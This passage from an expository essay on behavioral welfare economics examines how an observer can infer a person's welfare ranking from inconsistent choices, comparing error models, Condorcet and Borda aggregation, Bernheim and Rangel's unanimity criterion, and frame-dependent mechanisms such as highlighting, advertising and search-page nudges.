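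Now suppose C and R are nearly tied. L is worth 60 points, C 42 and R 40, and each error is below 15 points. On the first occasion the voter judges all three correctly and reports L ≻ C ≻ R. On the second she rates L at 48, C at 52 and R at 50, and reports C ≻ R ≻ L. These are the same two reports as before, so an observer who assumes small errors will again conclude that C is her best party, even though L is worth 18 points more to her.

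This mistake cannot be detected from the two reports, since they pass the test in Proposition 3 and lead to a unique answer. Further reports might well refute the assumption, because this voter could produce any of the six rankings.

The rule holds even if the options are unevenly spaced, as long as options two places apart in the true ranking differ by at least twice the largest possible error. If L were worth 80 points, the rule would hold despite the near-tie between C and R, because L would be too far from both to change places with either. The rule can fail when a third option is close enough to change places with either member of the nearly tied pair. An observer who has only rankings cannot check for this, because rankings don't show how far apart the options are.

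There is good evidence that people make more errors when options are close in value. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, describe this as one of the most robust findings in psychology. It holds when people judge which of two lights is brighter or which of two sounds is louder, and similar patterns appear in choices between favorite colors and between gambles. The error rate falls gradually as the difference grows, which supports the idea that people most often confuse options next to each other in their ranking, but not that they never confuse options beyond a certain distance apart.

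### Making large errors unlikely instead of impossible

Rubinstein and Salant suggest that a mechanism can allow for rare large errors by assigning a probability to each possible report. The observer then picks the welfare ordering under which the actual reports were most likely.

Condorcet, who applied this idea to groups of voters, assumed that the options have a correct ranking and that each voter compares any two of them correctly with the same probability, above one half. If the majority's verdicts on all the pairs form a ranking, that ranking is the most likely to be correct. But the verdicts may form a cycle. If three voters report L ≻ C ≻ R, C ≻ R ≻ L and R ≻ L ≻ C, majorities prefer L to C, C to R and R to L.

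*Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) credits Condorcet with a statistically correct rule for finding the most likely ranking. The rule counts the pairs that a ranking orders differently from each vote, and selects the ranking with the smallest total. It can be applied to one person's repeated reports, but it helps little with the original two reports. C ≻ L ≻ R, L ≻ C ≻ R and C ≻ R ≻ L each disagree with the reports twice, and the other three rankings disagree four times. The rule therefore establishes only that C is better than R, which the unanimity relation gave without any assumption about errors.

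Young also found that the option at the top of the most likely ranking is not always the one most likely to be best. Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate. It awards points by position, here two for first place, one for second and none for third. From the two reports, C gets three points, L gets two and R gets one.

The three-way tie arises because Condorcet's model treats all errors as equally likely, however far apart the options are. Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon (2004), in *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities*, let the probability of a correct comparison rise with the distance between two options in the true ranking. Write p(1) for the probability that the voter compares neighbors correctly and p(2) for options two places apart. Up to a common factor, the probability of seeing both reports is then

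- p(1)² (1 − p(1))² p(2)² if the truth is C ≻ L ≻ R
- p(1)³ (1 − p(1)) p(2) (1 − p(2)) if the truth is L ≻ C ≻ R or C ≻ R ≻ L

The first expression is larger whenever p(2) is greater than p(1), which breaks the tie in favor of C ≻ L ≻ R. With p(1) = 0.7 and p(2) = 0.9, an observer who initially regards all six orderings as equally likely should give C ≻ L ≻ R a probability of about 61%, and the other two tied orderings about 16% each. As p(2) approaches 1, the probability of C ≻ L ≻ R approaches 100%, which is the answer under the original small-error assumption.

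Probabilities also let the observer use how often the voter gave each report. Suppose she reports L ≻ C ≻ R three times and C ≻ R ≻ L once. Under the original assumption, the answer is still C ≻ L ≻ R, because the data set ignores repetition. With the probabilities above, the most likely ranking is L ≻ C ≻ R, and the fourth report looks like a rare large error. But if p(2) is 0.95 instead of 0.9, the most likely ranking is C ≻ L ≻ R. So the observer needs to know how often people make each kind of error, and a modest change in that estimate can alter which party comes out best. Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon show more generally that the most likely ranking depends on the chosen probabilities and need not match the majority's verdicts, even when those form an ordering.

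### What repeated reports can establish

The calculation also assumes that the voter's errors on one occasion are independent of her errors on another. One person's errors can be independent. Herzog (2014) describes an experiment by Stroop in which people repeatedly ranked weights that looked identical. Because they could not remember their earlier rankings, their errors were as independent as those of different people. But a voter can easily remember how she ranked three parties last month. If she repeats an earlier answer from memory, the observer will count one error several times.

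Independent errors can also mislead if they are lopsided. Suppose party y is better for the voter than party x by one point on average. On four days out of five, x seems better to her by one point, and on the fifth, y seems better by nine, so she picks x 80% of the time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that, for this reason, choosing x more than half the time does not reveal a preference for x unless the observer assumes something about the shape of the errors, such as symmetry.

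They propose using response times as a substitute for that assumption. People usually decide faster when one option seems much better than the other, so this voter should be quick on the days when she picks y. Let q be the share of occasions on which she picks x, and let F_x(t) and F_y(t) be the shares of her x choices and y choices that she makes within time t. If q is above one half, the observer can conclude that x is at least as good as y when

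F_y(t) ≤ (q / (1 − q)) F_x(t) for every t.

To pass this test, a voter must have picked x at least as often as y within every time limit. The voter in the example fails because her fastest choices are all for y. The method still assumes that larger perceived differences lead to faster decisions, but researchers can test this assumption more directly than one about the shape of an error they never see.

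All of these methods assume that the voter has a stable ranking behind her varying answers. Psychologists and economists have long debated this assumption for gambles, where people often choose the safer of two bets but then put a higher price on the riskier one. Many researchers concluded that people have no stable preferences and construct them as they answer. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) points out that stable preferences can also produce this pattern if choosing and pricing involve different amounts of error. Someone who prefers the safer bet might favor it 90% of the time when choosing but only 60% of the time when pricing.

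Across 323 earlier experiments, they could statistically rule out stable preferences in only about 20%, even under their strongest assumptions about errors and about differences between people. But when they used data that linked each person's choices to the same person's prices, and assumed that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, they rejected stability in roughly 80% of 84 groups of data. As O'Donoghue and colleagues note, such a rejection may mean that preferences are unstable or that the assumptions about errors are wrong.

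## A mechanism that overrules unanimous rankings

Even when a person ranks b above a on every occasion, an observer who assumes satisficing or small errors may be unable to tell which is better, but never has to conclude that a is better. Rubinstein and Salant give an example of a mechanism that requires this conclusion.

A person ranks four options on two occasions:

- First report: c ≻ b ≻ a ≻ d
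- Second report: d ≻ b ≻ a ≻ c

The reports disagree about every pair except one. Both put b above a. Small errors cannot explain these reports, because the first would reveal c to be better than d, and the second would reveal d to be better than c. Rubinstein and Salant therefore allow large mistakes, but assume that they always bring smaller ones with them. If the person reverses two options that are far apart in her true ranking, she also reverses everything in between. Formally, D(≻) contains every ordering that meets this condition:

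if x ≻ y ≻ z and the report ranks z above x, then the report ranks z above y and y above x.

Someone might make this kind of mistake by forgetting which end of a rating scale is the good one and filling in some or all of the list upside down.

### Working out the true ranking

An easier way to apply the condition is to cut the true ranking into stretches of one or more neighboring options and reverse the order within each stretch. The different ways of cutting it produce exactly the reports that the person can make.

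To see why, let t be the option she ranks first. She has put t above every option that is truly better than it, so the condition requires her to reverse the order of those better options too. No option worse than t can appear among them, because she would then have to rank that option above t, which is first. Her report therefore begins with a reversed stretch that runs from t to her true favorite, and the same reasoning applies to the rest of the list.

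Small errors are the special case in which no stretch contains more than two options. With ten options, the looser rule allows 512 reports for each true ranking, compared with 89 under small errors.

Reversing the same stretches a second time restores the original ranking, so the observer can find every candidate for the true ranking by reversing stretches of a report.

| Stretches reversed | Candidates from the first report | Candidates from the second report |
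|---|---|---|
| none | c ≻ b ≻ a ≻ d | d ≻ b ≻ a ≻ c |
| first two | b ≻ c ≻ a ≻ d | b ≻ d ≻ a ≻ c |
| middle two | c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ d | d ≻ a ≻ b ≻ c |
| last two | c ≻ b ≻ d ≻ a | d ≻ b ≻ c ≻ a |
| first two and last two | b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ a | b ≻ d ≻ c ≻ a |
| first three | a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d | a ≻ b ≻ d ≻ c |
| last three | c ≻ d ≻ a ≻ b | d ≻ c ≻ a ≻ b |
| all four | d ≻ a ≻ b ≻ c | c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ d |

Only c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ d and d ≻ a ≻ b ≻ c appear in both columns, so they make up the consistent set. They agree only in ranking a above b, so that is the only comparison the data identify. The reports also agree on only one comparison, but they rank b above a.

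The two reports rank c and d in opposite orders, so one of them has that pair the wrong way round. In both surviving rankings, c and d are at opposite ends. A report that reverses them must therefore reverse the whole ranking, including a and b. That report ranks b above a, so a must be better than b. The other report has c and d in the right order and swaps only the neighbors a and b.

This argument assumes that she never misplaces one option by a lot while keeping the others in order. She could violate this assumption just by overlooking one good feature of her favorite option. Rubinstein and Salant aim to show that such a reversal is possible, and they offer no evidence that people satisfy the assumption.

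Suppose instead that she misplaces at most one option on each occasion, by any distance. The reports differ on the order of c and d, so she misplaced one of those two on at least one occasion. On that occasion she ranked a and b in their true order, with b above a. Four welfare orderings fit both reports (b ≻ a ≻ c ≻ d, b ≻ a ≻ d ≻ c, c ≻ d ≻ b ≻ a and d ≻ c ≻ b ≻ a), and all of them rank b above a. An observer who finds both mechanisms believable and combines their results learns nothing about which of a and b is better for her.

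### The voter's reports under the looser rule

The voter in the previous section reported L ≻ C ≻ R and then C ≻ R ≻ L. If errors are small, only C ≻ L ≻ R fits both reports. The looser rule also allows two other rankings. For each of them, one report would swap two neighboring options and the other would reverse the whole ranking.

| True ranking | To report L ≻ C ≻ R, she | To report C ≻ R ≻ L, she |
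|---|---|---|
| C ≻ L ≻ R | swaps C and L | swaps L and R |
| L ≻ R ≻ C | swaps R and C | reverses everything |
| R ≻ C ≻ L | reverses everything | swaps R and C |

The three candidates disagree about every pair of parties. Majority rule doesn't produce a consistent ranking either, since two of the three rank C above L, two rank L above R, and two rank R above C.

The observer loses information only because the assumption is looser. The old answer is still possible, but the observer can no longer rule out a voter who reversed her whole ranking. The unanimity relation still ranks C above R, so in this case the observer learns less by assuming a mechanism than by assuming none.

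### Judging by choices alone

Bernheim and Rangel, who set out their criterion most fully in 2009, judge welfare without trying to recover a hidden ranking. Under their criterion, one option counts as better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available (Bernheim 2008, *Behavioral Welfare Economics*). If the person has a consistent ranking in each frame, and every set of options can occur in every frame, this criterion is the unanimity relation.

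For the four options, it implies that b is better than a and leaves the other five pairs open.

The criterion can also handle choices that do not form an ordering within each frame. One example is the person described earlier, who looks only at the first two items on a list and takes the better one. Her true ranking is z ≻ y ≻ x, and the list is x, y, z. She never takes x when y or z is available, so the criterion correctly ranks both above x. She takes y from the full list but z when only y and z are on it, so the criterion does not rank y and z against each other.

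The observer needs no theory of error because the definition refers only to choices. If two models predict the same choices, the criterion ranks the options the same way whichever model is true. The observer does need a reason to defer to choices. One reason Bernheim offers is that if someone always chooses A over B, and nobody can get her to choose B without misleading, confusing or coercing her, that is good evidence that A is better for her. Another, held by some libertarians, is that people are entitled to what they would choose, whether or not it makes them happier.

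Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gives a further argument. Suppose that the observer has already removed every choice that was identifiably a mistake. Bernheim asks for a welfare relation with three properties:

1. It has no cycles.
2. If the person never chooses y when x is available, x is better than y.
3. If the person chooses y from some set, nothing else in that set is better than y.

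Only his and Rangel's criterion has all three properties. By the second property, a suitable relation must include every comparison that the criterion makes. It cannot include any others, because ranking x above y when the person sometimes chose y with x available would violate the third property. The criterion cannot produce a cycle as long as the observer knows what the person would choose from the set of all the options in the cycle, because whichever option she chose, she would have chosen it over the one ranked above it.

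Rubinstein and Salant's example violates the second property, because they conclude that a is better even though the person ranks b above a every time. Bernheim regards that property as the only reasonable conclusion within an approach guided by choices. But the two sides disagree about whether to take unanimous choices at face value, so the theorem will not persuade someone who thinks that people can make the same mistake every time.

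### Why more observations usually leave less to say

The first report ranks all six pairs of the four options. Adding the second leaves only one of those comparisons, and a third report that ranked a above b would leave none. Under the unanimity relation, a new observation can remove a comparison but never add one. But an observer who assumes a mechanism can usually say more as the data accumulate.

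Rubinstein and Salant criticize the unanimity relation for being coarse in this way. Bernheim agrees that it may provide little guidance when choices are very inconsistent, but considers it honest to admit that the answer is unclear. He adds that a partial answer is sometimes enough. In his example, Norman has two football tickets, and the lowest price at which he would sell them depends on the frame but is always between $50 and $60. The observer can say that using the tickets is worth between $50 and $60 to Norman without deciding which frame shows their true value.

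The same method works for policies. Suppose that in frame f a person chooses as if maximizing y + U(x, f), where y is money and x is everything else. A policy that changes x from x₀ to x₁ and leaves y alone is then worth somewhere between

the smallest value of U(x₁, f) − U(x₀, f) and the largest, taken over all the frames f.

The policy makes the person better off if it costs her less than the smallest value, and worse off if it costs her more than the largest. If the cost is between the two, the criterion doesn't determine whether she is better or worse off. Adding another frame can widen this range but not narrow it.

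### Setting mistakes aside first

An observer can narrow the range by excluding choices that rest on a misunderstanding. In another of Bernheim's examples, Norma prefers bananas to apples and apples to pears. She chooses a yellow box over a red one because she remembers the yellow box as containing bananas, but it contains pears and the red one contains apples. Her choice of box is a poor guide to which fruit suits her. The observer can learn this by checking what she believed about the boxes, without a full theory of how she chooses.

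One objection is that the criterion would be wrong if it disagreed with what an observer would infer from knowing how someone's choices were distorted. Bernheim replies that evidence good enough to establish the distortion would also justify excluding or reinterpreting some choices. For example, if a person satisfices only when she has more than two options, the observer can keep only her choices between pairs.

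The reply works less well for the four options. Suppose the true ranking is c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ d, and the observer discovers that the person filled in the second report upside down. If the observer excludes that report, the first one remains, and it still puts b above a. If the observer reverses it instead, it becomes c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ d, which disagrees with the first report about a and b, so the criterion no longer ranks them. To conclude that a is better, the observer must also discover that the first report contains a slip. Rubinstein and Salant reach that conclusion from the two rankings and a general rule, without knowing what went wrong on either occasion.

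Some economists would exclude many more choices. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, discusses an approach that uses only choices made after rational deliberation. Norah's choice of snack depends on whether she is about to eat it. If there is evidence that immediate consumption makes her impulsive and that choosing well ahead encourages her to reason, an observer using most versions of this approach would infer that the apple is better for her. This gives a clearer answer than leaving the conflict open, but the observer needs evidence about how she made each choice and has to assume that deliberate choices serve her better.

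### How much does anyone know about the process?

Bernheim has built models of distorted choice himself and accepts that some are convincing, but in 2016 he objected that economists rarely understand decisions well enough to base welfare judgments on such models. To use one, they must decide what the person cares about, whether she has one set of preferences or several, and how those preferences turn into choices. Small details of a decision can change what people do, and models often predict badly outside the settings they were designed for. He cites leading theories of fairness, which economists developed to explain two-person bargaining but which failed to predict behavior in a three-person bargaining game.

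Such failures rarely eliminate a theory, because its supporters can say that other factors were also involved in the new setting, or adjust the theory to fit. Rubinstein and Salant defend their assumptions as testable, and some are, since Monday's choices in the shopping example refuted satisficing without recall. But passing a test does not show that a model is right, because a rival may pass it too.

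People can disagree about welfare even when they accept the same model of behavior. In Bernheim's example, a person chooses the option with the highest score s among those whose score u is above some threshold. Suppose only two products pass the threshold, p with the higher s and q with the higher u, so the person takes p. Norman thinks s measures how much a product stands out and u measures how good it is. To him, the person is a satisficer who took p because it was conspicuous, and q would have been better. Norma interprets the scores the other way around, so she thinks the person noticed both products and took the better one. Felicity thinks both scores are preferences, which the person struggles to reconcile. All three predict the same choices in every situation.

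Evidence other than choices might settle the matter. If people who get products with a high u report being happier, and a high s makes no difference, that would favor Norman. Bernheim expects reported happiness to rise with both scores, because attractive products also tend to stand out.

Economists face the same difficulty with a widely used model of impatience. Suppose someone takes $10 today over $15 tomorrow, but prefers $15 in 101 days to $10 in 100 days. In the model, she counts all future money at, say, half its value, so tomorrow's $15 is worth only $7.50 to her today. A common interpretation is that today's money tempts her and her true preferences treat all days alike. She should then wait for the $15 both times. Bernheim points out that her true preferences might instead halve the value of money with each day of delay, while anxiety about the distant future makes her give that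 future too much weight. She should then take the earlier $10 both times. He lists six interpretations of this model with different implications for welfare, and doubts that brain scans could decide between them. Scans show different regions responding to immediate and delayed rewards, but they do not show which response is the bias.

Manzini and Mariotti take the position of a policy maker who sees people with limited rationality making inconsistent choices. They argue for using models, while acknowledging the difficulties. Bernheim had already raised the relabeling objection against an earlier model of theirs, in which a person first rules out whole categories of options and then picks her favorite from the rest. The objection is that an observer could just as well say that the rule for eliminating categories expresses her preferences.

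The argument for a model is most persuasive when someone has to decide and the unanimity relation gives no answer. The shopkeeper must put either a or c at the front of the shelf, and a well-supported account of how customers search might help with that choice. Bernheim can accept this, since his approach allows the observer to use a model when there is enough evidence for it. The remaining dispute is over how much evidence is enough, and there is very little in the four-option example. Its mechanism fits the reports, but so does the assumption that the person misplaces one option at a time, which gives the opposite answer.

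### Is there a ranking to recover?

The economist Robert Sugden has a more basic objection. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize the common practice of treating inconsistent choices as consistent preferences plus errors. According to Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Sugden thinks this practice amounts to imagining a rational agent inside each person, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants. He finds this picture implausible and doubts that someone with perfect information, reasoning and willpower would necessarily have consistent preferences.

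Thoma turns the objection into a dilemma about what a hidden preference is. If it is actually in the person's mind, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against her better judgment. In the four-option case, the person would have judged a to be better all along while twice ranking b above it. That may happen sometimes, but it is hard to believe of every inconsistency. If the hidden preference is instead only what she would want under ideal conditions, it may have little to do with what she wants now. Thoma's example is someone who would lose all desire to read and learn if she already knew everything, which doesn't show whether reading is in her interest today.

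Thoma considers solving this problem by starting from what the person cares about and asking what sound reasoning would lead her to prefer. But sound reasoning may not lead to a single ranking. A London School of Economics blog article points out that basic desires, such as the desires for health and tasty food, are vague, and that there may be several acceptable ways to weigh them. Someone who chooses differently on different days may be weighing these desires differently, without making a mistake.

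The four options could easily be a case of this kind. Suppose that they are lunches with the following scores:

| Lunch | Taste | Health |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 |
| b | 3 | 3 |
| c | 4 | 1 |
| d | 1 | 4 |

A person thinking only about taste reports the ranking c ≻ b ≻ a ≻ d, and when thinking only about health she reports d ≻ b ≻ a ≻ c. Lunch b is both tastier and healthier than lunch a, so if she cares only about taste and health, b is better for her however she weighs them. Rubinstein and Salant's mechanism therefore gives the wrong answer about a and b, while the unanimity relation correctly ranks b above a and leaves open the comparisons that depend on the weights.

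Bernheim also came to doubt that people have a complete ranking in their heads. He thinks it more likely that they weigh the different parts of their experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and that the circumstances affect the weights. He sees this as a reason to leave some comparisons open.

Data that fit the assumed mechanism do not show that a hidden ranking exists. Under the looser rule, each report on three options rules out only two of the six possible true rankings, and it takes at least four different reports to rule out all six. Someone who invented a new ranking on each of three occasions would therefore always pass the test. A stricter mechanism, such as small errors, is easier to refute, but even a long record that fits it might come from someone who makes up similar rankings each time they are asked.

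Sugden proposes to stop ranking the options themselves and to count people as better off when they gain an option without losing any. This criterion implies that having all four lunches available is better than having three, but it gives a caterer who can serve only a or b no reason to choose one over the other. Sugden also applies his criticism to Bernheim and Rangel, because any ranking their criterion produces is independent of context. Thoma thinks their approach survives because it can treat conflicting choices as a sign that neither option is clearly in the person's interest, and it does not need a complete ranking hidden behind those choices.

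In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) defends the view that a person's welfare consists in satisfying their informed preferences. He replies to the objection about inner rational agents and to the charge that nobody could reconstruct these preferences in practice. Even if the defense succeeds, an observer with only two inconsistent reports still needs a way to find out the person's informed preferences.

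In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) argue that theorists should state which values they rely on when they define welfare. They warn that fixing a definition in advance may conflict with normative individualism, broadly the principle that people's own judgments should decide what is good for them. They still want to allow for mistakes, so they propose consumer autonomy, a weaker version of the idea that the consumer is always right.

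Kolmar (2026), in *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics*, goes further and argues that no one can infer welfare from behavior without assuming something about what people should value. Kolmar lists several things that behavior leaves undetermined, including how to divide up the alternatives, what preferences are about, and the rule by which people choose. The unanimity relation avoids assuming a choice rule but still requires assumptions about the alternatives and what preferences are about.

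In one of Bernheim's own examples, Norman orders his lunch a week in advance. He may pick a salad if he orders just after eating and a sandwich if he orders when hungry. If the time of ordering is only a frame, his choices conflict and the unanimity relation does not rank the two lunches. If he also cares about what he orders and when, a salad ordered at one o'clock and a salad ordered at four are different options, and his choices do not conflict. But then they give no guidance to someone else ordering for him. Bernheim recommends treating the time as a frame, largely because welfare analysis would otherwise be impossible. Norman's choices are the same on either view, so they cannot show whether that recommendation is right.

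## Highlighting, advertising and search pages: when the observer can see the frame

The circumstances behind a choice are often easy to record. A website can log which products it highlighted on each visit, and a search engine can log which results it put on the first page. Rubinstein and Salant describe a second version of their framework for such cases. Each entry in the data set pairs an observed ordering with the frame in which the person displayed it. The distortion function also depends on the frame, so D(≻, f) is the set of orderings that a person with welfare ordering ≻ might display in frame f. A welfare ordering ≻ belongs to the consistent set if, for every pair in the data, D(≻, f) contains the observed ordering, where f is the frame in that pair.

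An observer who has no record of the frames must allow for every possible frame on every occasion. This merges the sets D(≻, f) for all the frames into one larger set, which is a looser mechanism. Recording the frames can therefore rule out candidates for the welfare ordering but cannot add any. To use the record, the observer needs a theory of what each frame does.

### Highlighted products

A website may show some products in a special color, and a grocery store may place some near the cashier. Rubinstein and Salant assume that highlighting gives a product a bonus, which may be zero but is never negative and may differ between products. The frame f is the set of highlighted products, and D(≻, f) contains every ordering that meets this condition:

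if b ≻ a but the observed ordering ranks a above b, then a is in f.

It follows that if an unhighlighted product a ranks above another product b, a must be truly better. If b were better, only a highlight on a could have put a ahead. This holds even if b was highlighted, because a then ranked higher despite b's bonus. When a highlighted product ranks above another, the observer cannot tell which is better, because the bonus may be the reason for the ranking.

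Suppose a shopper visits a website twice and ranks three products:

| Visit | Highlighted | Observed ordering | What the observer can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | a | a ≻ b ≻ c | b is better than c |
| Second | c | c ≻ a ≻ b | a is better than b |

Together, the two visits identify the whole welfare ordering, a ≻ b ≻ c, whereas the unanimity relation ranks only one pair, a above b. An observer who knew about highlighting but had no record of it would learn nothing, because the website might have highlighted all three products both times, and then any welfare ordering would fit. If the record instead showed c highlighted on the first visit and a on the second, the data would refute the mechanism, because the first visit would reveal that a is better than c and the second that c is better than a.

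Rubinstein and Salant show that the consistent set contains exactly the orderings that agree with every comparison of this kind. Any ordering in the set must agree with them, for the reason just given. Conversely, suppose an ordering agrees with all of them but ranks b above a, although the shopper once ranked a above b. Then a must have been highlighted on that occasion, because otherwise we could infer from the data that a is better. The condition therefore holds in every frame.

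The data refute the mechanism if the comparisons form a cycle, and here an observer has to check for long cycles as well as short ones. For example, a shopper might make ten visits to a website that lists ten products. On each visit the website highlights every product except one, and the shopper ranks that one second from last. Each visit then reveals only one comparison, between the unhighlighted product and the one ranked below it. If the first visit reveals that product 1 is better than product 2, the second that 2 is better than 3, and so on until the tenth reveals that 10 is better than 1, the only cycle runs through all ten products, so the data from any nine visits would not refute the mechanism.

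An observer who controls the website could stop highlighting products, and the shopper would then choose according to her true ranking. But many frames have no neutral setting. As Benkert and Netzer point out, a shop must arrange its products in some order, and an organ donation system needs a rule for people who never state a choice.

The inference also assumes that highlighting never makes a product less appealing. If a shopper takes the special color as a sign that the website is clearing unpopular stock, she may choose an unhighlighted product over a highlighted one only because the highlight put her off.

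### Counting advertisements

In Rubinstein and Salant's advertising example, choices also depend on how much better one product is than another. Each product x has a positive utility u(x), which measures how good it is for the person. The frame is the number of advertisements i(x) she has seen for each product, and she chooses as if maximizing i(x)u(x).

Suppose she buys product a when she has seen three advertisements for a and one for b, but buys b when she has seen two for a and one for b. The first purchase implies 3u(a) > u(b), and the second implies u(b) > 2u(a). Together these give

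2 < u(b)/u(a) < 3,

so b is better. The ranking comes entirely from the second purchase, in which she took b even though a had more advertising. The first purchase sets the upper limit on the ratio, and alone it would not have revealed which product was better.

An observer is unlikely to know that the effect of advertising is exactly proportional to the number of advertisements. If the effect grows with the square of the number, the two purchases imply 9u(a) > u(b) and u(b) > 4u(a), so b is still better, but by a factor of between 4 and 9. The ranking also stays the same for any number of products and any positive power p. If utilities u(x) explain the data when the effect is i(x), then u(x)^p explain the data when the effect is i(x)^p, and they rank the products in the same order. An observer who is unsure of the power can therefore trust the ranking, but not an estimate of how many times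 better b is.

The two purchases do rule out some mechanisms. If advertisements repelled her, so that she maximized u(x)/i(x), the first purchase would imply that u(b) is less than a third of u(a) and the second that it is more than half, so no utilities fit both purchases. She also can't have been ignoring advertising, because her choice changed when only the advertising changed.

If the effect isn't a power of the number of advertisements, the ranking of three or more products can depend on the shape of the effect. Suppose a ranks above b when a has one advertisement and b has two, and b ranks above c when b has four and c has three. If the effect is proportional, u(a) is more than twice u(b), and u(b) is more than three quarters of u(c), so a is better than c. But if four advertisements multiply utility by twelve while the other effects stay the same, u(b) need only be more than a quarter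 of u(c), and these comparisons don't determine whether a is better than c.

The proportional formula also gives a product with no advertisements a score of zero, however good it is. A more serious problem is that advertisements can be informative. Benkert and Netzer's definition of a frame excludes anything that gives the person new information about the options. If the shopper learned from an advertisement that product a lasts twice as long, her choice of a after seeing it may be a better guide to her welfare than her earlier choices, and the observer should not correct for the advertisement.

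### Choosing a search page for someone else

A nudge is a change in how options are presented, meant to improve people's choices without removing any options. Benkert and Netzer try to learn from a person's own choices which frame would serve her best, whereas advocates of nudging have often assumed that people should save more or eat more healthily. They assume that a welfare ordering ≻ and a frame f together determine exactly one observed ordering, d(≻, f), so the set D(≻, f) has only one member.

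In one example, a search engine shows a shopper four products, a, b, c and d, with two on the first page and two on the second. Some may be out of stock or too expensive. If she can buy anything on the first page, she takes the best product available there and never looks at the second. Otherwise she takes the best available product on the second page. Her choices therefore follow her true ranking within each page, but she always chooses an available first-page product over a second-page one, even if she would prefer the second-page one.

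Her true ranking is c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ d, which the observer doesn't know. With a and b on the first page, her observed ordering is a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d. The observer can infer that a is better than b and that c is better than d. With a and d on the first page, her observed ordering is a ≻ d ≻ c ≻ b, so the observer can also infer that a is better than d and that c is better than b.

| Possible welfare ordering | Fits with a, b on page one? | Fits with a, d on page one? |
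|---|---|---|
| a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d | yes | no |
| a ≻ c ≻ b ≻ d | yes | yes |
| a ≻ c ≻ d ≻ b | yes | yes |
| c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ d | yes | yes |
| c ≻ a ≻ d ≻ b | yes | yes |
| c ≻ d ≻ a ≻ b | yes | no |
| a ≻ d ≻ c ≻ b | no | yes |
| c ≻ b ≻ a ≻ d | no | yes |

The ideal first page contains the shopper's two best products, because she then never misses a better product by stopping early. After the first observation, six candidate rankings remain. Each of the four products is in the top two in at least one ranking, but none is in the top two in all six, so the observer has no reason to prefer any page. The second observation leaves four rankings, and a and c are the top two in all of them, so the observer now knows that a and c belong on the first page.

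The observer still doesn't know whether a or c is the shopper's favorite, but doesn't need to, because the shopper will choose correctly between them once they are together on the first page. The observer can then learn the rest of her ranking from her choices, because b and d are also together.

In this model, the observer doesn't need a record of the pages. The shopper always ranks the two products on the first page above the other two, so the top two products in each observed ordering are the ones on the first page she saw. The observer can't infer highlighting from the ordering in the same way, because a product may be at the top with or without a highlight.

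Each observed ordering comes from one customer's repeated choices, which websites can track with cookies. Benkert and Netzer suggest that eye-tracking or browsing records could show whether people really search this way. They also cite the economist Ran Spiegler's warning that firms may respond to a nudge in ways that cancel its benefits. If the search engine starts choosing first pages by this method, sellers have a reason to change what they offer.

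### When the display changes but the standard does not

Suppose that the same shopper satisfices with perfect recall and that her two best products, c and a, are always good enough. The frame is now the order in which the products are displayed. If they are displayed alphabetically, she reaches a before c and chooses a whenever it is available. Her observed ordering is a ≻ c ≻ b ≻ d.

The observer can conclude that a and c are the top two, followed by b and then d. But the choices of a person whose true ranking is a ≻ c ≻ b ≻ d would show the same ordering. Both people take whichever of a and c comes first, so an observer could watch the shopper under all 24 possible displays and never learn which of the two is better for her. Someone choosing the display needs to know this, because putting a first leads both people to take a, which is the better option for only one of them.

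The Monday choices in the earlier satisficing example did not have this problem because at most one product was good enough that day. Benkert and Netzer assume a fixed standard that at least two products always meet, so the display always determines which of the best two is chosen.

The University of Zurich's *Nudging Does Not Necessarily Improve Decisions*, an account of the published article for general readers, illustrates the same contrast with a restaurant menu. If a diner takes the first satisfactory meal, an observer can learn hardly anything from her order about what she likes most. If she considers only the first three of five meals and picks the best of them, an observer can infer her preferences from her choices and find a better menu. The account's claim that nudging cannot improve a satisficer's decisions is slightly too strong. Moving c ahead of a would help the shopper whose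 favorite is c, but nobody can learn from her choices that this is the right move.

### Which rankings can choices reveal?

Benkert and Netzer call a welfare ordering ≻ identifiable if the person's behavior could eventually distinguish it from every other ordering. Formally, for each other ordering ≻′ there must be at least one frame f in which

d(≻, f) ≠ d(≻′, f).

They also need a way to compare frames. One frame is at least as good as another if the person chooses at least as well under it, whichever products are available and whichever remaining candidate is her true ranking. This is equivalent to requiring that, for every remaining candidate, any pair of options the first frame puts in the wrong order is also in the wrong order under the second. A frame is optimal if it is at least as good as all the others.

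The search example met this standard after two observations. Benkert and Netzer prove in Proposition 1 that observing the person in every frame meets it, by revealing an optimal frame, if and only if her welfare ordering is identifiable. The result assumes that every welfare ordering has at least one frame that causes no mistakes, though that frame may differ between orderings.

To prove the first half, suppose that her ordering is identifiable. Once the observer has seen her choose in every frame, her ordering is the only candidate left. There is some frame in which she makes no mistakes, so no other frame can be better for her.

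For the second half, suppose that a different ordering ≻′ leads to the same behavior as ≻ in every frame, so both always remain candidates. Because some frame causes no mistakes for ≻, an optimal frame must also cause none for ≻, and the same is true of ≻′. In an optimal frame, a person with either ordering would therefore display that ordering, so the two people would behave differently, which contradicts the assumption.

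The proposition is about what the observer could eventually learn. It does not require the observer to finish learning the ranking before choosing a frame, as the search example shows.

### Frames that leave no trace

Even when no frame can be shown to be optimal, the observer can sometimes rule out a bad one. Benkert and Netzer construct an example with two possible welfare orderings that differ only in how they rank a and b, and that lead to the same behavior in every frame. The first frame makes the person rank a above b, and the second makes her rank b above a. The third makes her rank a above b and also rank c and d in the wrong order. The observer can reject the third frame because the first is better under either ordering, but can't learn from her behavior whether the first is better than the second.

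For some mechanisms, even this is impossible. A distortion function has the frame-cancellation property if

d(d(≻, f₁), f₂) = d(≻, f₂) for every welfare ordering ≻ and all frames f₁ and f₂.

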